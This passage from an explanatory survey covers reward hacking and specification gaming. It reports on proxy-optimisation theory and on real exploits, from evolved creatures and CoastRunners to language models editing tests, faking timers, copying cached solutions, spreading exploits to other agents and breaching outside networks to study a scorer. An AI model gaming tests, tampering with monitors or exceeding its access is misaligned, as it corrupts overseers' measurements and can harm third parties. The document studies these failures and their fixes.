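Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the majority of the checkers on 83% of medical criteria, but optimisation doesn't sample a judge's decisions evenly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers rather than its overall accuracy. The model with the higher proxy score may not be the better one. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a training method that relied less on doubtful scores ended with a lower proxy score than the standard method (0.549 against 0.564) but a higher score from an independent judge (0.317 against 0.271).

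Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, as in *DAPO*. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, considers such checks better grounded, but warns that incomplete tests and exploitable rules can still allow unintended behaviour. Under the geometric account, true performance could rise and then fall in the same way when a check is incomplete, but the rubric experiments can't show where it would peak.

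### How true is the gold score?

All of these experiments use a substitute for the true objective. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. For example, a rater may prefer a reply that only appears to do what she asked. The gold model would pass that mistake on to the proxy, and optimising the proxy would look like progress on both scores. Their curves therefore measure how well the proxy imitates the gold model, and real performance could start to fall before the gold score does.

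In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the true reward is a formula the researchers chose. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy measures the patient's health risk and the "true" reward measures the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. That may be a failure for a patient who can barely afford insulin, but a patient with more money might be glad to have paid for the lower risk, in which case the same result would be an improvement.

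AI judges have a different weakness, because their errors can change as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues point out that a gold judge that is too harsh by a constant amount would lower the whole curve without bending it, but one that grew harsher as the answers changed could bend it. They accept that their two curves can't rule this out, and they give more weight to the answers themselves, which became less varied and more like templates late in training.

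Mahmoud and colleagues show that a gold judge's verdict can reverse depending on its instructions. They had the same three checkers compare answers to medical questions from before and after training with the stronger judge, the run that had looked safest when checked criterion by criterion. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

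Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the checkers agreed with human experts about as closely as experts agree with one another. This supports using the checkers to decide whether an answer meets a written criterion, but it is weaker evidence about whether a patient who followed the advice would later be glad of it.

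## Why do rich, open-ended environments make the gap larger?

A model that answers medical questions can only write text, and nothing it writes changes the rubric. An agent working inside a company's computer network can do far more, and some of its actions change how it is scored.

In chess, by contrast, the usual reward covers everything the player cares about. The rules define every legal move, and one short rule is enough to determine correctly whether anyone has won in any position, even though there are more positions than anyone could examine.

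Now suppose the online shop puts an agent in charge of the software behind its website and penalises the agent for every outage a monitoring program records.

| | Chess | The shop's software |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Legal moves | Any commands the agent's permissions allow, in any order |
| What decides the result | The rules and two players | Customers, staff, suppliers, attackers and other programs |
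| What counts as success | Winning | A working site, safe customer data, sales, code that staff can still maintain, and more |
| Source of the score | The final position | A program on the same network |

### More ways to reach a high score

Suppose the shop gives its agent more access in stages, with these invented results for a month:

| The agent controls | Its best-scoring policy | Outages recorded | Outages customers suffer |
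|---|---|---|---|
| The website's code | Repair faults | 2 | 2 |
| The release schedule as well | Repair faults and block every update | 1 | 1 |
| The monitoring settings as well | Record only outages longer than a day | 0 | 10 |

Giving an agent more access never lowers the best score it can attain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the general result that if the old options stay available at no extra cost, adding new ones can't lower the highest expected value an agent could achieve by its own criterion. Performance on the true objective can still fall. For example, blocking updates prevents an outage but leaves known security holes open, which neither column of outages shows.

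Extra options can also help. If the agent controlled the release schedule, it could install updates at night, when few people are shopping. Extra options do harm when they add a policy that scores higher than the old ones on the proxy but lower on the true objective. A richer environment allows more such policies, although a weak agent may never find them. Pan and colleagues found some experimental evidence of this when they gave their traffic agent finer control and its true reward dropped.

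### Outcomes that nobody considered

A designer can check a proxy only on the situations she thinks of or samples. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) calculate how accurate a proxy must be in a world with finitely many states in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. People give each state a value from 0 to 1. The designers accept an agent if its values differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states, and the agent then steers the world towards whatever it values most. In this model, a proxy counts as catastrophic if unlimited optimisation always drives the true value down to the lowest level in that world.

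Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent chooses the one state in four that it is wrong about. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. Excluding such proxies therefore requires agreement on every state. Each extra switch doubles N, so 20 switches have about a million settings and 40 have about a trillion. A proxy that was right about 99.9999% of a trillion settings would still be wrong about a million of them.

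The requirement is looser if people consider many states perfect. If M states are perfect and the states have at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if β is at least (M + 1)/N. The proxy has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a terrible one, because otherwise the agent might settle on a perfect state. With 20 switches and 1,000 perfect settings, the designers can tolerate an error rate of just under 0.1%.

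These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, not that training would produce one. Most single errors are harmless because they don't make the proxy rank a terrible state highest. But at any fixed error rate, a proxy makes more errors in a larger world, and only one of them needs to do this for the proxy to be catastrophic.

A larger world can also hide the error for longer. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe starts with some probability for each state, multiplies it by e^(k × score), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number k measures optimising power. In an invented network with 20 switches, 1% of the settings are worth 0.9, one is a crash worth 0, and the rest are worth 0.5. The proxy is right about all of them except the crash, which it scores as 1. If every setting is equally likely at the start, the results are:

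| Optimising power (k) | Chance of the crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| 90 | 44% | 0.51 |
| 150 | 99.7% | 0.003 |

At a power of 30, a designer who ran 100 trials would have an 83% chance of seeing no crash. At the four-state junction, the same optimiser does worse from the start. The average true value falls from 0.5 with no optimisation to 0.26 at a power of 10, so the designer would soon notice the problem.

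In these examples the proxy is exactly right almost everywhere, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it leaves out whole attributes of the world. Cross and colleagues cite Neth's criticism of that model, that a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than people's values. They model proxies of this kind and find a condition under which some of these are catastrophic too.

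Counting states can exaggerate the difficulty. Chess has vastly more states than a junction with 20 switches, but its designers still achieve complete agreement between the loss and what they want, because they use a general rule instead of scoring each position separately. A railway designer could similarly forbid any setting that puts two trains on the same piece of track. The number of states matters when no short rule covers them, and nobody has such a rule for the shop's software.

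### A score that the agent can change

No legal move in chess changes the rule for deciding who won. But the shop's monitor is a program on a network that the agent controls, so the agent can lower the outage count either by preventing outages or by changing how the monitor counts them. Changing the monitor may take one line of code.

The shop could move the monitor to a computer that the agent can't reach. That would restore part of what makes chess safe to score, but the monitor would still need information from the website. If it tests the site by requesting a page every minute, the agent could learn to recognise those requests and answer them promptly while real customers wait. Trained systems have found many exploits of this general kind. Even chess is no longer a closed environment if a program can edit the file that stores the board.

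### Telling a catastrophe from a disappointment

Most of these failures would be annoying rather than disastrous. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) look for a standard that separates the two. They reject comparing an agent with the best possible one, because a system can fall well short of the best and still be useful. They also reject comparing it with the worst possible performance, which is how Cross and colleagues define a full catastrophe. The worst possible performance is what a capable and malicious agent could bring about, whereas the usual worry about misaligned AI is harm as a by-product of some other goal.

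They use two other reference points. Baseline value is what people can expect if they deploy no agent at all. Orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events that carries no information about their preferences and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program describes. If V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, a performance V is η-catastrophic when

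V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

Here η, which runs from 0 to 1, roughly measures how much of the benefit of past and continuing human activity the agent undoes. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline, so it counts as catastrophic only for a tiny η.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid with one most desired square and one most dreaded square. People have already moved the world close to the desired square and would keep moving it closer. With the chosen settings, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 is from the good starting position and 3.7 is from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

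Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks, to argue that the drop matches an ordinary idea of catastrophe. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world with a billion cells, each with one of 440 possible contents. A very short program can fill every cell at random. The result would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, but also none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that this player dreads, so it would be much better than the worst case. They think no program that short could describe a city worth having. They admit that the argument is informal and that someone could contrive a programming language in which the ideal city had the shortest description.

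An agent that acted at random in Minecraft would hardly damage the city. Tearing it down takes competence.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In an earlier paper, the same three researchers ask how much a designer would have to specify to prevent such a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent is rewarded for reducing power outages. Sensors trigger protective shutdowns when their readings cross a safety threshold, and each shutdown counts as an outage, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. These changes leave the network exposed to a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch the reward against any one failure after noticing it, but the researchers claim there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

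In the model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then knows exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper compares its true performance with two levels:

- The primordial value is what to expect from an equally capable agent whose objective carries no information about what people want.
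- The contemporary value is what to expect from the best policy that anyone could choose without specific information about the environment or the true reward.

In the interesting case, the contemporary value is much higher than the other value, so simple behaviour is safe but skilled pursuit of an unrelated goal is not. The designer wants the agent's average performance to reach a safety threshold between the two.

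The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the environment could bring it about. Since the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, the paper averages this over the possible environments. Let a be the highest such average for any outcome. If the agent's expected performance is at least the threshold V†, the paper's first theorem states that

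I ≥ (1/a) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

I is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Any fixed-length message containing what the agent needs to know about the true reward must be at least that long. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward at that level. The σ̄/2 term allows for negative rewards. The KL factor follows the earlier formula for two replies, with base-2 logarithms to give the answer in bits.

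A simple case shows where the division by a comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe. The outcomes fall into L groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pursue the highest-scoring outcome in that group.

1. The designer has to make the top-scoring outcome safe often enough in all L groups, because any of them could be the one that matters.
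2. Rewards in different groups are independent, so what the designer specifies about one group is no help with another.
3. The cost is therefore L times the cost for one group. Each outcome has a 1/L chance of being attainable, so L is 1/a.

The designer has to decide how to score outcomes without knowing which ones the agent could reach. Someone who already knew would have to score only those.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.01, the KL factor is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, a safe proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward.

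The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, roughly half the size of a 100,000-word novel in plain text, and language models train on trillions of words. But a choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so a designer relying on human ratings would need at least 2.3 million choices, about 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues collected from their gold model. How hard it is to supply that much information therefore depends on how much a system can learn about people's values from ordinary text.

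To justify calling the required amount prohibitive, the paper needs much smaller numbers in the formula. With the threshold still at 0.5, the bound comes to:

| V̄ + σ̄/2 | If a is one in a million | If a is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes | 290 gigabytes |
| One in a million | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10^−100 | 21 megabytes | 21 terabytes |

Making safe outcomes extremely rare raises the bound only by a factor of about 70, because the bound depends on the logarithm of rarity, whereas making outcomes a million times less attainable raises it by a factor of a million.

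The paper does argue for much larger amounts. It treats an outcome as the complete record of what a coding agent will observe, including every prompt, all the data it reads and every test log. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The terabytes are hard to justify because the KL factor depends on how difficult it is to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far easier than writing one out in full. For that factor to reach one terabyte, the second coin's probability would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

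Attainability supports the argument better. No agent could arrange exactly which customers visit a website in each second of a year, so the attainability of most exact records must be far below one in a trillion. But the formula uses the most attainable outcome, and an agent that could cut off all its inputs could produce a blank record almost every time. That record's attainability, a, would be close to 1, so the bound would drop to a few bits and the theorem would no longer show that a safe proxy is hard to write. Writing one could still be hard, since the blank record might be a disaster.

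### What the bound assumes

The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible doesn't help predict how good any other outcome is. Real preferences are much more regular. For example, a shop that doesn't want to lose its customers' data on Monday won't want to lose it on Tuesday either.

A second theorem in the same paper relaxes this by sorting outcomes into cells, where the reward is the same throughout a cell and independent between cells. The designer knows which outcomes share a cell. The formula is the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. In chess, the cells could be won, drawn and lost games. A strong player can win with high probability against most opponents, so the bound shrinks to a few bits even though each exact sequence of moves is extremely unlikely.

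According to the paper, such regularities probably wouldn't solve the problem for the coding agent's designer. Suppose that each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. The chance of reaching the cell is then no greater than the chance of reaching a single outcome in it, so the bound doesn't shrink.

The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that a cell holds 10 million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. If that is the most attainable cell, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. Outcomes of equal value needn't be equally attainable. For example, two website logs that differ only in the order of the visitors are equally good for the shop, but only one may match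 what the visitors will do. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. The paper calls its own version of regularity extreme and leaves a fuller treatment to later work.

The theorem allows for leaving things alone to lead to good results, but it also assumes that the range of attainable outcomes carries no information about what people want. People have shaped what is possible as well as what happens by default. The shop has backups because someone wanted lost data to be recoverable, so an agent that can restore the data could infer something about what people at the shop want. Marklund and colleagues themselves stress that the ordinary course of events reflects human preferences, through past activity, continuing activity and evolution, which adapted people to the oxygen already in the air. An agent capable enough to bring about almost anything would learn less from the range of outcomes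 it could attain.

The paper also assumes that nobody revises the objective after deployment, though it acknowledges that a designer could do better by giving feedback as the agent acts, or by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Another assumption is that the agent fully maximises the proxy. Many deployed systems have fixed parameters and don't explicitly maximise anything while they run. They might still behave as if they did, and the paper leaves open when that would make them dangerous.

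An early version of the paper measured catastrophe against the performance of a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues now call that definition problematic because it works only if such an agent would do great damage, which depends on the environment. An agent whose only goal was to keep one file unchanged might achieve it and leave everything else alone. Orthogonal value avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what any agent would achieve. The inequality still holds after the change, but someone applying it would have to show separately that falling to the primordial value is a disaster in the given environment.

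### Useful results from a poor proxy

The same paper proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' law, which assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. The agent starts with a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that distribution. A small λ keeps the agent close to where it started.

For any limit on the bits of information the designer can supply, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a higher expected true value than the contemporary value. The only further condition is that the starting policies can differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

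The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is unrelated to true value, so a slight preference for higher scores favours the better policies on average. Suppose two starting policies have true values of 0.7 and 0.5, so that choosing evenly between them gives an average of 0.6. If the proxy reproduced the true values without scaling them down, and the noise cancelled out, a λ of 1 would raise the probability of the better policy to about 55% and the average value to 0.61. With a scaled-down copy, the gain at the same λ would be smaller, and with a large λ the agent would mostly select for noise.

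The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't identify them or imply that the gain will be large. It also assumes that errors don't favour any particular kind of behaviour. The shop's count of outages violates this assumption because it systematically favours an agent that interferes with the monitor. If interfering is already common among the starting policies, even slight optimisation could make the site worse.

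## What loopholes have learning systems found?

The shop's website agent is hypothetical, but since the 1990s researchers have recorded many real systems that scored well in ways nobody wanted. The fault can lie in any of three places:

- The objective is at fault if it rewards something the designer wouldn't endorse even when all the software works as planned.
- The environment is at fault if a simulator, test program or security barrier doesn't work as the designer assumed.
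- The learned goal is at fault in cases of goal misgeneralisation, such as the agents that kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone.

A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the repair would be a different score, better software or different training experience.

### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Some of the earliest cases come from digital evolution. A program generates many candidate designs, scores each with a formula called a fitness function, and makes slightly altered copies of those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers whose experiments surprised them.

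In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. The fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but the early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some of them somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

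Falling is an easy way to earn this score. If a 20-metre pole topples without slipping, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, averaging 1 metre per second over the ten seconds. Evolution could change a creature's body as well as its movements, so it could reach that speed by making creatures tall instead of coordinating their joints to walk. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. The fault was in the objective, because the simulated gravity had worked correctly and the repair changed what counted towards the score.

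Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, but Krcah watched them and saw that they weren't jumping. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, which fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Like the conditions added to the Outcome Pump, the new score ruled out one unwanted result but allowed another.

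### A braking force too large to record

In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they kept mechanical stress low on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

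Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. A number stored in a fixed amount of memory may return to zero when it gets too big. For example, adding 1 to a 16-bit counter at its maximum of 65,535 gives 0. The evolved software produced a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, and therefore recorded no stress on the pilot.

Pilots would endorse a gentle stop, so the objective was reasonable. The fault was in the environment's arithmetic, which could be fixed without rethinking what makes a good landing.

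We can't infer from these accounts how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions. They also warn that hindsight bias, which Fischhoff measured in experiments, makes the results seem easier to predict than they were.

### The boat that didn't finish its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect success in the race.

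The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time, just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

The game worked as its makers had built it, so the fault was in the objective. OpenAI had no obvious reason to doubt the score, because people who play a racing game usually try to finish the race. OpenAI notes that an agent that learned by copying human players would also try to finish.

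Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, classify this as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving rewards for steps towards a goal. Van Roy's example of the agent that stays in the intermediate state forever has the same fault. One way to avoid it is to give each situation s a number Φ(s) that measures progress, and to set the reward for moving from s to s′ at

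Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the boat gains 1 point for every 100 metres it gets closer to the finish and loses 1 for every 100 metres it moves away, driving in a full circle earns nothing overall. Adding rewards of this form to an objective doesn't change which policy is best. But the designer needs a sound measure of progress, and the game's score wasn't one.

### Inventions and exploits come from the same search

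Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising results. In the first, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the robot wasn't touching the block. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. In the second, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with Move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal.

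AlphaGo and the block-stacking system both searched for behaviour that raised their reward. Move 37 was a discovery and the flipped block an exploit because only AlphaGo's reward, winning, was the right one for its task. The stacking system was rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face, which it could raise by flipping the block instead of stacking it. A ban on surprising strategies would have ruled out both.

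Krakovna and colleagues place such results on a spectrum from inventions to exploits and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two. Lehman and colleagues describe a case that falls somewhere in between. Digital evolution produced an optical system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as the best designs from another method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Whether this system is an invention or an exploit depends on what the designers would accept.

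Designers can limit a system's ingenuity, but doing so can also prevent useful behavior. An agent that only copied people would finish the boat race but would be unlikely to find a move that no expert would play. A robot that couldn't turn a block over would have to stack it some other way, but it also couldn't pick up a block that had landed upside down.

Better search also makes errors in the reward more serious. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. Pan and colleagues saw this when larger networks learned to stop cars on the side road.

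Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the task specification, so they would also treat Feldt's overflow as a specification error. They imagine a system that directs traffic, whose designers assume, perhaps without stating or even noticing it, that the routing network has no security holes. On this view, a software bug matters because it makes one of the designers' assumptions false. That is a good reason not to dismiss simulator bugs as irrelevant to real systems, but it is still useful to know whether to repair the score or the software.

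### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Programmers check their code with tests, which makes the number of tests passed a convenient reward. GenProg, a system that used digital evolution to repair faulty programs, selected candidate repairs by this number. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and without them the scorer gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors.

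The objective was incomplete in the empty-list case, since the tests never required the original numbers to appear in the output. The file deletion was possible because of a fault in the environment, which shouldn't have let a program under test delete the answers.

Language models now produce similar exploits. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites June 2025 findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of increasingly sophisticated cheating by frontier models such as OpenAI's o3. In one kind of exploit, a model replaced the timing function to trick the scoring program. A clock the model couldn't alter would prevent this, so the environment was partly at fault. But a human programmer would know that tampering with the clock doesn't make a program faster, which raises the question of what the model had learned to pursue.

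To measure this tendency, Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. In some versions they changed a single expected answer, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measured how often it did so.

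The researchers used 103 short programming problems and 349 repair tasks from real software projects, each in both versions. The main instructions told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong test. When the researchers changed a single expected answer, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the software repair tasks, compared with 2.9% of the short problems.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. These results are for the versions with contradictory tests:

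| Change | Tasks | Exploit rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: above 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repair | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| An option to flag the task for a person and stop | Software repair | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |

The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, though it could not do both. A high exploit rate under these instructions could reflect a reasonable guess about which demand mattered more. But the rates for GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% on the short problems when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests.

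Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced the exploit rate almost to zero but lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Making them read-only preserved that performance and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly exploited the tasks by editing the tests. It didn't stop other methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

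The models weren't being trained during the experiment, so its scoring rule can't have taught them to exploit the tests. Most likely, they had already learned to treat passing tests as the goal. Most models exploited the tests more often when they had a fuller set of software tools, and Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the models' earlier training mostly used such tools. If that training rewarded passing flawed tests, the original fault was in an earlier objective. If the tests were sound but the models learned to value passing them for its own sake, the fault was in the learned goal. The experiment can't show which of these happened.

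The rates also don't measure how often models exploit tests in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Models were more likely to exploit the impossible version of a task if the original was easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

### A visible score and a hidden one

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied exploitation before and after training. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), a set of small environments, for language models. The model moves around a text grid and receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wants. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

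One environment, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The observed reward comes from crossing arrows in the right direction, and the hidden reward comes from progress around the track. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow. But its average hidden reward was 12.7, higher than its observed reward of 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and did better on both measures, with 48.4 and 24.1. GPT-5-mini's loop was therefore a poor strategy even by the observed reward, and the model may have misunderstood the task rather than skilfully exploited the reward.

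Çağatan and Zhao found a clearer case when they trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of observed reward but almost no hidden reward, because they moved back and forth over one arrow. Before training, all four models did badly and showed no such gap.

Çağatan and Zhao think the models explored too little, since they found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap. Such problems persisted across the environments they tested despite the usual remedies, including giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and adding randomness.

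The reward may explain more of the Boat Race result. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned only about two points more observed reward than the trained models' loops. A model that had tried both would have had little reason to prefer laps, so the failure came from the objective as well as the search.

In Absent Supervisor, another of the environments, a shortcut crosses a square that the designer wants the agent to avoid, but the observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. Without training, GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of hidden reward. It took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so it wasn't exploiting the supervisor's absence. Training widened the gap between the two rewards in the smaller models, because taking the shortcut increased the observed reward whenever the supervisor was absent.

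A correct reward didn't guarantee success either. In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards were identical, but models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, since reaching either ended the episode. Drowning early also lost fewer points than wandering for a long time. This was a failure of learning, but not goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues use the term, because the models did badly even in training.

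### Copied answers in a training run

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a much larger agent exploited loopholes during training. The researchers trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of work at once, including software repair and office tasks. In the CodeWorld environment, the agent had to add a feature to a software project, and tests determined its reward.

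The environment still contained copies of the finished code in places such as build folders and package caches. In one early run, the agent retrieved such copies in 12.33% of its attempts at CodeWorld tasks, and those attempts made up 42.84% of all rewarded attempts. At most about 29% of all attempts can therefore have earned a reward (12.33 / 42.84 ≈ 0.288).

The second percentage matters more for what the agent learns, because the training method compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts. One earns a reward of 1 by copying the finished code, and the other seven are honest failures that earn 0. The copying attempt scores 1 above the average of the others and each honest failure scores 1/7 below, so training makes the agent more likely to copy and less likely to repeat the honest attempts.

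If an agent can't solve a task honestly, copying may be the only behaviour that training ever rewards. Such tasks are common in CodeWorld. Before training a model on its feature-development tasks, the researchers had it attempt each one eight times, and it failed every attempt on 83% of them.

The copied code could satisfy a customer who wanted the feature, but the researchers wanted an agent that could write new features when no finished copy existed. The tests measured whether the code worked, which was a good sign of skill only if the agent had written the code itself. Zhang and colleagues removed the copies they had identified and protected the test files. They did not need to change the reward, so the main fault was in the environment.

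The office tasks had a different problem. A language model helped to grade the agent's work, and it was too lenient about commands that the software couldn't read. One attempt received full marks even though the software had rejected 90 of its commands. Two training steps later, every attempt in the batch contained rejected commands, and the agent's rewards were collapsing.

The researchers first deducted 0.1 points for each badly formed command, but the rewards collapsed again. They then shortened the attempts, and the rewards collapsed a third time. Finally, they ended each attempt with no reward at the first badly formed command, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps. The grader had been rewarding careless work, a fault in the objective that took no ingenuity to expose.

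### Exploits that spread between agents

Companies increasingly have several agents work on the same code, so one agent can encounter another's exploits. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models against deliberately weak tests. Stricter tests, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the solutions were genuine. Training raised the pass rate on the weak tests well above the rate on the strict ones.

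The researchers then showed code from two of the trained models to other agents as examples. Some leading models often copied the exploit into their own solutions, while others, including GPT-5.5, almost never did, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Reviewing the code before accepting it reduced the number of exploits, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

Hu and colleagues gave the models information about the test program's weaknesses before or during training, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would discover such exploits unaided. Correcting the past rewards of the agents that copied the code might not be enough, because those agents picked up the exploit from code they hadn't written.

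### When exploits spoil the measurement

Exploits can also make it impossible to tell how capable a system is. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Such an estimate can depend heavily on whether attempts that used exploits count as successes.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours. A model solves 40% of them without exploits and passes another 15% with exploits. If the exploits count as failures, its success rate is below half, and its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 55%, and the horizon is longer than any task in the test, so estimating it requires extrapolation.

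Neither rule shows whether a model that exploited a task would have solved it if the exploit hadn't been available. To find out, someone has to close the loophole and run the test again, and a capable model may then find another.

A test can also harm people outside it. For example, agents in a cybersecurity test that are meant to attack only a practice network could break into another company's computers to find out how the test's scorer works.

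The environment would clearly be at fault for letting agents in a test reach another company's systems. Stronger barriers would address that, but they wouldn't explain why the agents put so much effort into studying the scorer. Knowing how a scorer works helps any system that is trying to score well, whether it intends to solve the task honestly or has learned to value the score itself. The break-in alone couldn't show which was true of these agents.

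## Can people's later judgements be used as the training signal?

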